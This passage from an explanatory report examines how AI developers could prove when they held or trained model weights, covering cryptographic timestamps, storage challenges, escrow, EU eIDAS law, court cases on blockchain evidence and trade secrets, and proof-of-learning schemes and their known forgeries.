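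Hash functions can also become insecure over time. The protocol dates from 2001, and its examples use MD5 and SHA-1. Researchers have since found ways to make two different files with the same hash using either function. A developer with two such files could timestamp their shared hash and decide later which file to reveal. Nobody can do this with SHA-256 today, but records about AI models may have to last for ten years or more.

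The remedy is to timestamp the evidence again before the old method fails. *Evidence Record Syntax (ERS)* (Gondrom, Brandner and Pordesch, 2007) describes two kinds of renewal. One is *timestamp renewal*, which is used when the authority's signature is the weak point or its certificate is about to expire. The developer hashes the old token and gets a new timestamp on the hash, which doesn't require the weights.

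If the hash function in the Merkle tree is becoming weak, the developer needs a *hash-tree renewal*. The developer must read the original files again, hash them with a stronger function together with the old evidence, and get a new timestamp on the result. For 1,000 checkpoints, that means reading 140 terabytes, which takes about 39 hours at a gigabyte a second. Deleted checkpoints can't be renewed, but this doesn't affect the proofs for the others. If a customer or former partner still has a copy of a deleted checkpoint, the proof of its July date will no longer be reliable.

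Gondrom and colleagues also warn that people may not find out that a method has been broken until later. They recommend keeping at least two separate records that use different hash functions, authorities and signature methods. A program can calculate both hashes in one pass over the weights. Software for both kinds of renewal already exists, for example the open-source library documented in Bouncy Castle's *Class ERSEvidenceRecord*.

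Large quantum computers would mainly threaten the signatures. Sharif notes that the signature method in his proposal could not resist them. If the hash function remains secure, renewing the timestamp in time will be enough.

### Proving that the weights are no older than a date

All these timestamps prove only that the data existed by a certain date. To prove that the data was created after a certain date, the developer needs an unpredictable public value, such as the hash of a new Bitcoin block or a number from a service that publishes random numbers.

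The value can date the weights only if it influences training, because attaching it to the finished checkpoint's hash would date just the stamp.

Training programs use a number called a *seed* to generate their random choices, including the starting weights and the order of the training texts. The developer can build the public value into the seed as follows:

1. It sorts the training texts by their hashes and combines them in a Merkle tree together with the training program.
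2. It has the root stamped, and names in the stamped record the public value it will use, for instance the first Bitcoin block after noon on 6 July.
3. When the value appears, it calculates the seed = SHA-256(root, public value).
4. It generates the starting weights and shuffles the texts with this seed, using the stamped program.
5. It has the final checkpoint stamped when training ends.

The sequence of the first three steps matters. If the public value determines the shuffle, the developer can't choose an order to fit a rival's model, which was the trick at the end of the previous section. It must commit to the texts before seeing the value, or it could pick texts that happen to fall in the right places. It must also name the block in advance, or it could try hundreds of blocks and keep the most convenient one.

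The developer could still write the correct seed in its settings file but train with a different one, so a verifier has to check that the weights depend on the seed. The verifier can repeat part of the training, which a later section covers, or use the test by Kuditipudi and colleagues for traces of the training order.

To rule out a spring model with a little extra training, the verifier should also ask for the run's first checkpoint and compare its starting weights with those the seed produces. In real training runs, engineers also add data or adjust the mixture partway through, and each change needs a new timestamped list and a new public value.

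In the running case, a value from 6 July and a stamp from 30 July would place the run within a 24-day window. The run needed almost all of that time on 10,000 chips, so its actual start and end dates could differ only slightly from those two dates.

### Who had the file, and which file it was

Anyone who knows a hash can have it stamped, as the partner's email on 29 July showed. The developer can do a bit better by signing the root with the company's key before sending it to the authority. The stamp then covers the signature, which shows who was claiming the checkpoint on that day. It also prevents a rival from copying the root from a public log and claiming it.

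The signature still doesn't show that the developer had the weights. The developer can strengthen the evidence by putting the company's name in front of each tensor's data before hashing. Nobody can calculate these hashes from the ordinary ones, so somebody must have run the full 140 gigabytes through the program with that name. But the partner could have done this for the developer. Showing that the developer itself could read the file requires a test at the time, such as the storage challenges in the next section.

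Another trick is to timestamp many files and reveal only one. Suppose the developer timestamps 50 versions of its model on 30 July and tests them all for dangerous abilities in August. It then shows a regulator the genuine, correctly dated timestamp for the safest version and says it always meant to release that one.

The developer should therefore have to state each file's purpose when it stamps the file, for instance by including in the tree a register with the entry "release candidate". It should also have to disclose how many files the tree contains. Gondrom and colleagues describe how to check that a stamped group consists of certain files and no others, so if the developer has presented the files as a group, it can't leave out the other 49 without detection.

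The developer could also keep a second, secret series of stamps with another authority. The tokens don't name the customer, so a regulator can't search for the developer's stamps. But the regulator can decide in advance to accept only stamps from one named log, signed with one registered key. The developer could still keep the secret series but couldn't use it as evidence.

Converted copies are the most common problem for honest developers. Hashing tensors works for changes of file format but not for rounding, so the rounded 35-gigabyte version of the model will never match the original's root.

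The best remedy is to make the conversion repeatable. If the developer keeps the original checkpoint, the exact version of the conversion program and any data it used, a verifier can run the conversion again and compare the hash of the result with that of the released model. This works only if the program produces the same bits every time.

Sharif proposes a signed record for each conversion. It contains hashes of the original, the converted copy and the conversion program, along with how much rounding changed each layer. An unusually large change in one layer may mean that someone altered the model during conversion. The record needs its own timestamp, or the developer could write it after a dispute began. A developer without such a record can fall back on the ancestry tests from the previous section, or on what Balan and colleagues call soft bindings, which are fingerprints or watermarks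 that survive a change of format.

Encryption causes a similar problem, because a stamp on an encrypted copy covers only the encrypted bytes. Gondrom and colleagues warn that someone may be able to choose a different key or method that decrypts the same bytes into different contents. They also note that a developer that deletes the encrypted copy must be able to recreate it exactly. Hashing the weights before encrypting them is simpler.

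### Model signing and the IETF draft

*Model signing* attaches a developer's name to a model so that customers who download it can check that nobody has tampered with it. The developer hashes the files, lists the hashes and signs the list. Sigstore, a free signing service supported by the Open Source Security Foundation, is widely used.

With Sigstore, an engineer can log in with her work account and receive a certificate that is valid for only a few minutes. She signs the list, and the service records the signature in a public log. Because the certificate expires so soon, a verifier needs reliable evidence of when she signed. Sigstore also offers software for running a timestamp authority. The software's template policy, in the copy distributed by Debian, requires timestamps to be accurate to within one second.

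A Sigstore signature from 30 July 2025 would give the developer in the running case both a date and the signer's name. But competitors could see from the public entry that the engineer had signed something that day. A developer that prefers to sign privately with its own long-lived key would have to get the signature timestamped, because it could otherwise claim any date.

Sharif notes that Sigstore covers neither the training data nor the model's answers. His proposal adds both in a chain of signed records. The first record covers the training texts, the second the weights, the third any converted copy of the weights, and the fourth the machines that run the model. The last record is a signature on every answer. Each record contains the hash of the one before it, so a verifier can start with a single answer and work back to the training data.

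Signed answers could provide useful evidence about dates. A customer who had saved one on 30 July would have a file, which the developer had no access to, containing the hash of the weights and the time, signed by the developer. Sharif writes that no production system signs individual answers in this way.

The chain offers little protection against forgery by the developer itself. Sharif discusses an attacker who steals the company's main key and forges every record. In a dispute about dates, the developer already has that key and could create the entire chain in one afternoon, with timestamps spread over several months. The proposal addresses this by using outside timestamp authorities. Without them, the only evidence for the recorded times is the developer's word.

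The proposal also has no official standing. It is an individual *Internet-Draft*, a working document that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards. The first version is dated 31 March 2026 and expires on 2 October 2026, and the IETF says such drafts should be cited only as work in progress. The timestamp protocol of Adams and colleagues, however, went through the IETF's process and has been a Proposed Standard since 2001. The IETF has no standard for model attestation, so a developer's claim to comply with one would be false.

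### Qualified timestamps in the EU

Under Article 41 of the European Union's eIDAS Regulation, which governs electronic signatures and similar services, the date and time on a *qualified* timestamp are presumed to be accurate, and the data it covers is presumed to be intact. An opponent who disputes the date on a developer's qualified timestamp therefore has to show that it is wrong.

A timestamp is qualified under Article 42 if it ties the time to the data in a way that reasonably rules out undetected changes to the data, uses an accurate time source linked to Coordinated Universal Time, and carries the signature or seal of a qualified provider. National authorities supervise these providers.

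The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/1929* (2025) sets out the technical standards for qualified timestamps. Providers that follow them must keep their signing keys in certified hardware, scan their networks for weaknesses every quarter and run a penetration test at least once a year. They must also support the protocol of Adams and colleagues, so a developer can use the same software for qualified and ordinary stamps. The regulation took effect only in October 2025, but a stamp from 30 July 2025 can still be qualified because providers may show in other ways that they meet Article 42.

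An ordinary timestamp doesn't get the presumption, but a court can't reject it just because it is electronic or not qualified. The United Kingdom has kept both rules in its version of Article 41, *Legal effect of electronic time stamps*. US federal law has no equivalent presumption for timestamps, so a developer there would rely on the certificates under Rules 902(13) and 902(14).

The presumption covers the date and the data. If the Commission accused the developer in the running case of lying about 30 July, a qualified stamp would make it very hard to dispute that the hash existed on that date. The Commission could still argue that the developer didn't have the weights, or that the stamped checkpoint isn't the model the developer released.

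Other services under the same regulation can fill part of this gap. With qualified registered delivery, the law presumes that the identified sender sent the data and the identified recipient received it at the stated time. A developer could send the root to its regulator this way on 30 July. It could also deposit the checkpoint itself with a qualified archiving service, and the law would presume that the file's contents and origin were as recorded for as long as the provider preserved it. The European Commission adopted the technical standards for archiving, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2532* (2025), only in December 2025, so archiving is more of an option for future models.

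Blockchains have a weaker legal position than qualified timestamps. Sorge and Leicht (2022) suggest that the two are interchangeable to some extent, because a blockchain can preserve data and the order in which people stored it. The eIDAS Regulation now has a category for *qualified electronic ledgers*, but the legal presumption for these ledgers covers only the records' order and integrity. An earlier draft, quoted in a presentation by the identity company Bit4id, also included a presumption that the date and time were accurate, which the final text omits.

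A qualified ledger must be created and managed by one or more qualified providers, so Bitcoin doesn't qualify. Under the European Commission's Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2531, users of a qualified ledger must sign or seal their records with a qualified certificate, which links each record to a name. The provider must disclose any waiting time before a record becomes final. A developer that wants a date the law presumes to be accurate can put its root in such a ledger, but it should get a qualified timestamp too.

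### Blockchain evidence in Marseille and China

On 20 March 2025, a court in Marseille accepted blockchain timestamps in a copyright case, *AZ Factory v Valeria Moda*. The fashion brand AZ Factory had accused a clothing wholesaler of copying two prints by its founder, Alber Elbaz. According to Goodwin's *France Takes Pioneering Step in Recognizing Blockchain Time-Stamping as Proof of Authorship* (2025), the brand had recorded the sketches on a blockchain on 5 May and 15 September 2021, through the service BlockchainyourIP. The court awarded AZ Factory €11,900 in damages, according to The Fashion Law's *AZ Factory Nabs Landmark Win in Blockchain-Backed Copyright Case* (2025).

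A bailiff had certified the timestamps, and it is unclear how much this affected the ruling. In DDG's *Blockchain and video* (2025), the lawyer Vincent Fauchoux argues that the court treated the blockchain records as independent evidence, because it used their dates rather than the later dates of the bailiff's certificates. Fauchoux represented AZ Factory, so he has an interest in a broad reading of the ruling. The court did accept the 2021 dates, but it might not have done so without the bailiff's certification. Goodwin describes the ruling more narrowly, as one about blockchain timestamps that a bailiff had certified.

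The decision doesn't resolve most of an AI developer's difficulties. It comes from a court of first instance, so other French courts don't have to follow it. None of the three accounts mentions a challenge to the timestamps, such as a claim that AZ Factory had stamped many designs and revealed only two. The court also didn't have to decide whether a hash proves possession of a secret file. It could compare Elbaz's sketches with the wholesaler's clothes visually, and the brand had sold the designs under his name.

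Chinese courts began accepting such evidence earlier. DDG describes a 2018 case from Hangzhou as the country's first. A media company had found that another firm had published its article online without permission. The media company used an outside platform to save screenshots, the page's source code and the platform's logs, and recorded their hash on a blockchain. The court examined the platform's reliability, checked that the hash and the time matched, and ruled for the media company.

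In a 2019 case about a photograph, the Beijing Internet Court used its own blockchain, Balance Chain. The court recorded the evidence there when the photographer's side submitted it, compared the hashes, found that they matched, and accepted the evidence as authentic. A court's own chain can show that nobody has changed a file since the court received it, but proof of the file's earlier history still depends on the private platform.

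In both Chinese cases, the platform had saved a public web page, so it had access to the contents it was dating. A developer's checkpoint is secret, and a service that receives only 32 bytes can't check whether they come from a finished model, an unfinished one or 140 gigabytes of random numbers. The developer would have to give the weights to the court or a neutral expert, and the expert would have to recalculate the root and run the model.

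## Proof that the developer held the files

A developer can keep the hash of a checkpoint after deleting the weights, or get the hash from a partner without ever having the weights. In either case, it can give a regulator the correct hash when asked.

To test whether the developer has the file itself, the regulator has to ask for something the developer couldn't have calculated in advance. *PORs* (Juels and Kaliski, 2013) describes a simple way to do this. The regulator sends a secret random number, called a key, and the developer hashes the key and the file together. Each key gives a different result, so the developer needs the whole file every time.

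With SHA-256, the key has to come before the weights. SHA-256 processes its input from beginning to end and carries forward only a few dozen bytes of intermediate results. If the key came last, the developer could save those bytes, delete the 140 gigabytes of weights and still answer every challenge.

Juels and Kaliski consider this method too demanding for storage companies, which would have to read a customer's entire file for every check. The verifier would also have to calculate and store an answer for each planned check while it still had the file. These demands matter much less for a single checkpoint. Reading the whole file takes only a couple of minutes, and a regulator that has never had the weights can store the developer's answer and check it when an expert gets access to them.

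### Asking for random blocks

A regulator that wants an immediate check can ask for random pieces of the file. The developer first cuts the weights into roughly 34 million blocks of about 4 kilobytes each and publishes the root of a Merkle tree built from them. For each block the regulator picks, the developer sends the block and the 26 neighbouring hashes that connect it to the root. The regulator must insist on the blocks themselves, because otherwise the developer could keep about a gigabyte of block hashes and delete the weights.

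If the developer lacks a fraction *f* of the blocks, each random request has a probability of 1 − *f* of landing on a block it has. The probability that at least one of *k* requests exposes the gap is:

1 − (1 − *f*)^*k*

If 1% of the blocks are missing, 460 requests have a 1 − 0.99⁴⁶⁰, or about 99%, chance of hitting at least one missing block. *Remote Data Checking Using Provable Data Possession* (Ateniese, Burns and colleagues) gives the same example. With 300 requests the chance is 95%, the level of assurance in *Towards Privacy-assured and Lightweight On-chain Auditing of Decentralized Storage* (2020). File size hardly matters, so 460 requests work as well for 34 million blocks as for 10,000. Answering them reveals less than 2 megabytes of the developer's weights.

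Smaller gaps take more requests to find, with about 4,600 needed to detect a loss of 0.1% with the same probability. Juels and Kaliski add redundant data to the file, typically making it about 15% larger, so that the owner can repair small losses and random requests only have to detect large ones. A storage customer needs this protection because a single wrong bit can ruin an encrypted file. It matters less in a dispute about a date, because a developer with 99.9% of a checkpoint on 30 July effectively had the model.

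Ateniese and colleagues call their method *provable data possession*. The file's owner uses a secret key to calculate a small tag for each block of the file, and stores the tags beside the file. The storage company combines the requested blocks and their tags into one short proof, so the challenge and the reply are each just over a thousand bits.

This method assumes that the owner prepared the file and distrusts the company storing it. In the running case, the developer under suspicion prepared the file. If it also made the tags, it would know the secret key and could make valid tags for blocks of nonsense, so a neutral party would have to make the tags from the real weights. The Merkle tree needs no secret key, but somebody still has to check eventually that its blocks form a working model.

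The details of a scheme can also be wrong. *Dynamic Provable Data Possession Protocols with Public Verifiability and Data Privacy* (2017) describes an attack on an earlier scheme. A server that stored only one block could pass a check on many blocks by using that block repeatedly.

Failing a challenge doesn't prove that the developer lacked the model. A developer that held only the rounded 35-gigabyte version on 30 July would fail a challenge on the original weights, even though it could run the model.

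### Dating the answer

A correct answer proves possession on 30 July only if both the challenge and the reply have reliable dates. If the regulator sends a fresh key at noon and the developer gets a trusted timestamp on its reply at 12:05, somebody must have read the whole checkpoint during those five minutes.

If the reply wasn't timestamped, the developer could have calculated it after the date in question, from a file it didn't yet have on that date. A developer that knew the key in advance could also have calculated the reply early and deleted the weights before that date. The regulator therefore needs its own dated record of when it created and sent the key.

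A developer that wants to create evidence before any regulator takes an interest can use a public random value as the key, as long as it first states in a timestamped record which source the value will come from and when.

Each test covers only a few minutes. A developer that passes on 30 June and 30 July may have deleted the checkpoint after the first test and copied it back before the second. Frequent tests at unpredictable times make this harder, but they can't show continuous possession.

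### Getting the answer from someone else

Networks that pay members to store files have a similar problem, which *Towards the Blockchain Massive Adoption with Permissionless Storage* (2024) calls an *outsourcing attack*. A member promises to store more data than it has room for, then quickly fetches the data from other members when it needs to answer a challenge.

Some schemes counter this with slow encodings, as *Dynamic proofs of retrievability with low server storage* (2020) explains. A member must store the file in a form that takes a long time to calculate, then answer questions about it sooner than the member could recalculate that form or fetch it from another server. The storage network Filecoin uses this kind of check.

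Slow encodings deter a member who wants to save money on disks, but a developer could have a cooperative partner store the encoded file and respond to challenges on its behalf. *Dynamic proofs of retrievability with low server storage* notes that many of these schemes assume members won't cheat when cheating is against their financial interest. For a developer facing a large fine, paying a partner to store the file might cost much less than the fine.

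A time limit doesn't help much with the keyed hash either, because the partner could calculate it as fast as the developer and send back the 32-byte result. The developer could also copy the whole checkpoint first, which takes just under two minutes over a 10-gigabit connection.

The regulator would do better to send an inspector, who disconnects the developer's machine from every other machine before revealing the key. A correct answer then shows that the whole file was on that machine. That is enough if the question is whether the developer held the checkpoint on 30 July, even if it copied the file there that morning.

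### Checking a promise to keep weights

In November 2025 Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every model it releases for as long as the company exists. Outsiders have no way to tell whether a company has deleted an old model. A 2026 proposal would use storage challenges to let outsiders check such promises, partly so that future AI models could trust the promises too.

Under the proposal, the company would register a model's fingerprint when it archives the weights, then regularly publish a short proof that it still has the matching file. Anyone could check the proof without seeing the weights. By the proposal's estimate, storing a large model would cost about $10,000 over 30 years, well under 0.1% of its training cost.

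A company could register a file full of zeros and preserve it, so an outside auditor would have to certify that the registered file is a real model. The proposal suggests giving this job to auditors who already have access to the model for safety tests. It might still be difficult to connect the file to the model that customers used. To help with this, the company could publish its first proof on the day it releases the model, or an auditor could compare the archived model's answers with old answers from the model customers used.

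The published proofs would also be evidence of when the company held the files, but only from the first proof onwards. They would give a regulator no information about models the company never registered.

### Leaving a copy with someone else

A company can pass a storage challenge and still refuse to hand over the file, as Juels and Kaliski acknowledge. Depositing a copy avoids this problem. The developer in the running case could encrypt the checkpoint on 30 July and send it to an archive or escrow agent, which would record the sender, the time and the hash of the encrypted file. The developer would keep the decryption key. In a later dispute, a court's expert could decrypt the deposit and run the model.

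Until the developer hands over the key, the agent can't tell the encrypted weights from 140 gigabytes of random numbers. If the developer loses the key, nobody will ever be able to tell the difference. The developer should also timestamp the root hash of the unencrypted weights on the day of the deposit, so that it can't later choose a key that decrypts the deposit to something else.

A deposit shows that whoever used the developer's account had the encrypted file when they uploaded it. It doesn't show who trained the model or whether the developer kept its own copy. The deposit also creates another copy that thieves could target, though they would need the key to decrypt it. The 2026 proposal favors storage challenges over escrow because the challenges create no new copies.

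### Replaying saved answers

The developer can also record what the checkpoint does. On 30 July, the developer could use a public random value to choose 100 prompts from a long list, run the checkpoint on them and have the answers timestamped. A year later, an expert could run the disputed checkpoint on the same prompts and compare the answers.

The texts may differ even if the checkpoint is genuine. Different chips round numbers slightly differently, and once one token differs, the rest of the answer can change. The developer should also save the probabilities the model assigned to each possible next token, so the expert can check that they match within a small margin. This comparison may work for a rounded copy that would fail a hash check. But a checkpoint saved the day before might give almost the same probabilities, so a match may not identify the exact file.

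Carrone, Kingston and colleagues designed a stricter system, CommitLLM, for customers who want to check that a company used the model it advertised. The company makes a commitment when it produces an answer, and the customer can later audit the answer on an ordinary processor. In the researchers' measurements, the system added 12 to 14% to the work of running the model. Auditing an answer from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model took 1.3 milliseconds per token, so a 1,000-token answer would take 1.3 seconds.

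CommitLLM is for models with public weights. If the developer used a similar system with its secret checkpoint, the audit would have to wait until an expert had the weights.

Saved answers don't prove that the developer held the weights, however closely they match, because anyone with online access to a model can collect answers from it. If a partner let the developer send prompts to its model on 30 July, the developer could stamp genuine answers without ever having the weights.

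### Files held by employees and suppliers

All these tests concern a file that some machine can read. A court may also have to decide whether the company controlled the file. If an engineer keeps a checkpoint on a drive at home without telling anyone, she possesses it in the technical sense, but her employer may not legally possess it.

xAI's trade-secret case against OpenAI shows how hard it can be to connect employees' files to a company. Elon Musk's AI company sued in September 2025, after eight engineers and executives had allegedly left for OpenAI that summer. It accused two of them, Xuechen Li and Jimmy Fraiture, of taking source code. Li had allegedly uploaded the entire code base to a personal cloud account, and Fraiture had allegedly copied code to his own device, according to Mondaq.

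Judge Rita Lin dismissed the complaint on 24 February 2026 but allowed xAI to amend it. "Notably absent are allegations about the conduct of OpenAI itself," she wrote, as Daily Journal reported. According to Mondaq's *XAI V. OpenAI* (2026), xAI hadn't alleged that OpenAI received the secrets, put them into its systems, or required either man to hand them over to get a job. xAI did allege that employees had downloaded files while negotiating job offers and had exchanged encrypted messages with the same recruiter, but Lin found that this wasn't enough to suggest that OpenAI had encouraged theft.

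A court order that xAI had won earlier weakened its case. The order barred Li from working at OpenAI until xAI confirmed that he had deleted its files, and OpenAI withdrew his job offer. Because Li never started work there, xAI had no basis for claiming that OpenAI had used the files through him.

In March, Lin denied xAI's request to pause the case for six months while it looked for evidence. She said xAI should have investigated before suing, according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Denied Pause to Investigate in Tossed Suit Against OpenAI* (2026).

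xAI's last version of the complaint relied on a presentation that Li gave while OpenAI was recruiting him, in which he had allegedly disclosed training methods for xAI's Grok 4 model. Mondaq's *File First, Pay Later* (2026) explains that the complaint failed on two points. xAI hadn't plausibly alleged that OpenAI knew it was hearing trade secrets, and passively receiving a secret doesn't count as acquiring it. Lin also held that asking a new hire to talk about past work isn't the same as encouraging theft, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026).

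Lin dismissed the case on 15 June 2026 without giving xAI another chance to amend its complaint, calling it "futile" for xAI to continue (The Straits Times, *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk’s xAI*, 2026). OpenAI then asked for about $1 million in legal fees. Lin refused on 30 September because xAI's claims, though inadequate, weren't "objectively specious" (Konnath, *OpenAI Loses $1M Fee Award After Defeating SpaceXAI Suit*, 2026).

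Lin was judging xAI's allegations, so the court never examined what OpenAI actually had. Under trade-secret law, a company is also liable only if it acquired, disclosed or used the secret; possession alone isn't enough. A regulator enforcing a reporting duty might not have to prove acquisition, disclosure or use. But if it found a checkpoint in an employee's personal account, it would still need evidence connecting the file to the company, such as messages from the employee's manager or a copy on a company server.

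In a lawsuit filed against OpenAI on 10 July 2026, Apple alleges that one of its former engineers downloaded confidential files from its network while working for OpenAI. It also alleges that OpenAI, directly or through its company io, had one of Apple's suppliers carry out a secret metal-finishing technique. Both allegations are still unproven, but the second, if true, would show that a company can benefit from a secret process without having the instructions on its own computers.

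Courts can also draw conclusions from how quickly a company develops something. In *WeRide v. Kun Huang* (2019), a rival company demonstrated advanced self-driving abilities ten weeks after a former employee's last day at WeRide. Mondaq reports that WeRide's expert called independent development in that time impossible, and the court found this enough to support a preliminary injunction. In the running case, a court could similarly infer that the weights came from elsewhere if the developer's only chips arrived on 28 July, far too late for the 24-day training run.

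A company can also control files that it doesn't store. Frankel (2026) reports in *AI Reporter* that a Texas court ordered X Corp. to produce Musk's emails from SpaceX and Tesla because his roles in the companies gave him control over the emails. The ruling was about disclosing documents in a lawsuit, so it doesn't settle who possesses a model under an AI law. Still, a developer has a good argument that it controls the weights if its contractor must hand them over or delete them on request, and a much weaker one if the contractor can refuse.

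### Testing the claim about 30 July

Suppose again that a partner trained the model, emailed its hash to the developer on 29 July and sent the weights only in September. If the partner was willing to help the developer deceive a regulator, it could also have helped the developer pass most of these tests.

| Evidence from 30 July | How the partner could have helped |
| --- | --- |
| A reply to a fresh key, sent over the internet | By calculating the 32-byte answer |
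| Random blocks, sent over the internet | By supplying the blocks |
| An encrypted deposit | By uploading it through the developer's account |
| Stamped answers to random prompts | By running the prompts |
| A reply from a disconnected machine, with an inspector present | Only by giving the developer the whole checkpoint beforehand |

The escrow agent's connection logs might show that the upload came from the partner's data centre. That wouldn't prove fraud, because the developer might rent machines there. The regulator should then ask for the rental contract and find out whose employees could read or delete the checkpoint.

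The developer's claim to have held the weights could be true if the contract gave it control of them from 29 July, even though the first copy didn't reach its own servers until September. Its claim to have trained the model would still be false, and a storage challenge can't reveal that.

If the developer arranged none of these tests in July 2025, passing one in October 2026 would not prove that it held the files in July 2025. The developer would have to rely on evidence that already exists, such as the cloud provider's storage records or answers that an outside tester happened to save before the end of July 2025.

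## Training transcripts and proofs of training

The developer needs a *training transcript* to show that its own run produced the checkpoint. The transcript records the starting weights, the settings, the order of the training texts and some intermediate checkpoints in enough detail for someone else to repeat parts of the run.

Each training update takes the current weights and the next batch of text and produces slightly different weights. A verifier can therefore load the checkpoint saved at noon, run the recorded batches through the same program, and check whether the result matches the checkpoint saved at one o'clock. If the results match for every interval the verifier tests, somebody very probably did the training. A thief who copied only the final checkpoint lacks the earlier ones, and must either train the model again or forge them.

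A checkpoint that allows this is much larger than the weights alone because it also includes the *optimizer state*, the running averages that training programs usually keep for every parameter and use to calculate the next adjustment. A typical setup stores the weight and two averages for each parameter at four bytes each, for a total of 12 bytes per parameter, or 840 gigabytes for the model in the running case. Hourly copies over the whole run would fill about 480 terabytes, six times as much as hourly copies of the 140-gigabyte file.

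### A replay has no date

Rerunning the hour of training after noon gives the same result in October 2026 as it would have in July 2025. A transcript that the developer first produces in October 2026 therefore shows only that the training happened before then. If the developer trained the model in September 2025 and wrote July dates in its log, every replay would still match.

The developer therefore has to commit to the transcript during the run. Each time the program saves a checkpoint, the developer hashes the checkpoint together with the list of batches since the last one and gets the hash timestamped. By 30 July the developer would have several hundred timestamps, each showing that the run had reached a particular checkpoint by a particular hour. A single timestamp on the whole transcript on 30 July would show that the run was over by then, but not when it took place.

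Even hourly timestamps don't rule out a staged run. A developer that finished the model in spring could release the old hashes one by one in July, at a believable pace. A developer can rule this out by mixing an unpredictable public value into the seed (see the section on timestamps). It could also use a new public value each morning to shuffle that day's texts, which would tie each day's training to its date.

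None of this shows whose chips trained the model, because a partner could do the training and send the developer each new hash to timestamp.

### The first proofs and the first forgeries

*Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) turned the idea of replaying a training run into a protocol for settling disputes over stolen models and checking the work of outside computers that do part of someone's training. The proof contains weights saved at regular intervals, a list of the data used to reach each set of weights, hashes of that data, and the training settings.

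The verifier reruns the steps between two saved checkpoints and accepts the result if it falls within a set distance of the recorded weights. It has to allow some distance because different chips round differently. To save computing time, the verifier reruns only the largest updates in each pass through the data.

To prevent a thief from copying the proof and claiming to have published it first, Jia and colleagues propose that the developer encrypt it so that only the verifier can read it, sign it, and either get it timestamped or put it on a public ledger. The developer can keep the training data private until the verifier asks for it, but must publish hashes of the data in advance. Otherwise, the developer could invent data later to fit the checkpoints.

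The verifier must check the starting weights separately, because a thief could train a stolen model for a few more steps and claim that the stolen weights were randomly initialized. The verifier tests whether the starting weights look like random draws from the distribution the developer claims to have used. If the run started from an existing model, the verifier also asks for a proof of that model's training. A developer that built on another company's model would need to get this proof from that company.

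Jia and colleagues argued that forging a proof would take at least as much work as training the model. In the same year, *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2021) showed that someone with the final weights and the training data could forge a proof that passed the check with significantly less work than training.

Several members of the original team returned to the problem in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (Fang, Jia and colleagues, 2022). The paper found that a verifier could block the earlier forgeries by changing its settings. But it also presented new forgeries, tested on small image classifiers, that worked across different settings and took a fraction of the computation.

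One weakness was the allowance for rounding noise. The verifier rejects honest developers if the allowance is too tight and accepts forgeries if it is too loose, and nobody knows how to calculate the best value. Another weakness was that a forger could predict which updates the verifier would rerun. A stricter comparison stopped every attack known at the time, but Fang and colleagues couldn't prove that it would stop future attacks. They concluded that a provably robust check would require a better theory of how training works. Reuel and colleagues list robustness to forgery and use at large scale as open problems.

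In one experiment, Fang and colleagues trained small networks repeatedly with the same data and design, changing only the random choices. The final weights were farther apart than the typical length of the weight vector. So nobody is likely to arrive at another developer's final weights by chance. This helps with questions about dates, because a forger needs those weights before starting on the forgery.

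Suppose the developer timestamped its halfway checkpoint on 18 July, and nobody had the finished model until 30 July. A forger working backwards from the finished model could not have made that checkpoint in time. This argument fails if the developer stole the finished model from a rival in June, because it could then have forged a training history ending in the stolen weights and timestamped it piece by piece through July. Fang and colleagues call commitments a promising direction, and warn that developers will need to take particular care when committing to the training data.

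Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud's *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023) proposed "Proof-of-Training-Data", in which the developer commits to its random seed in advance so that it can't search for random choices that suit a forgery. The verifier can also test the transcript without retraining the model, because a language model briefly *overfits* to text it has just trained on, meaning that it predicts that text better than similar text it hasn't seen. Each checkpoint should therefore do unusually well on the batches that the transcript lists just before it. If the developer listed the wrong texts, the effect should be missing.

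This shows that the listed texts went into the model, but it does not rule out other texts. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) reports that the method rarely detects undeclared texts that a developer used alongside the declared ones.

### Training Witnesses

Liu and Sharma move most of the checking onto the developer's own machines. A second program runs beside the training program, records every update, and occasionally repeats one:

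1. Before an update, it records fingerprints of the weights and the optimizer state, and a hash of the next batch.
2. After the update, it records fingerprints of the new weights and optimizer state.
3. It calculates a random number from these records, the previous record and a one-time number for the run. In the tests, this number triggered a replay for about 1% of updates.
4. If there is a replay, it repeats the update from a saved copy of the old state and compares the results.
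5. It signs the record, which also contains the hash of the previous record, and then replaces the signing key with a new one.

The developer must commit to the result in the second step before it can learn in the third whether anyone will check it, which removes the predictability that helped earlier forgers. The same machine also repeats the same compiled calculation almost immediately, so rounding should cause fewer problems than when a verifier uses different chips.

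The fingerprints have to be quick to compute. If the example training run used 16 million tokens per update, it made 1.5 million updates, about one every 1.4 seconds. Hashing all the weights each time would slow training down badly, so Liu and Sharma use a *sketch* instead. The program multiplies each block of weights by a fixed matrix to get a much smaller block, then hashes the smaller block.

A cheat who changes only a few weights will almost certainly change the sketch. Keeping the sketch the same requires changing many weights at once, and then comparing even one randomly chosen weight during a replay may expose the change. Liu and Sharma tried to defeat the sketch on a model with 100 million parameters by searching for changes that would alter the model's answers but not its sketch. The sketch still exposed every altered model in their results.

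They tested the system on language models with 100 million to 2.02 billion parameters. Replaying 1% of updates almost always detected training texts that had been swapped, added or removed in the amounts that earlier research had found sufficient to plant harmful behaviour in a model. In a test on two GPUs over 100 million tokens, the system made training the largest model take at most 1.19 times as long and use at most 1.11 times as much memory.

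If the developer alters one update, the chance that it will be replayed is only 1%. As with missing blocks in a storage challenge, the chance that at least one altered update will be replayed grows with the number altered. It reaches 95% at 299 altered updates, which is about 0.02% of a run of 1.5 million. A developer who faked a substantial part of the run would have thousands of the faked updates replayed.

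All of this depends on the second program being trustworthy, even though it runs on the developer's machines. Liu and Sharma disguise its most sensitive part to make it hard to reverse-engineer, and they assume that the developer can't imitate it, extract its code or change it. A developer that did any of these could sign a perfect record of a run that never took place. Their mathematical proof uses a safer design, in which a cryptographic proof shows that the program ran correctly, but they chose the disguised version for speed. That trade-off may be reasonable for the public leaderboard of research models they built the system for, but a regulator who suspects a large AI company should be less comfortable with it.

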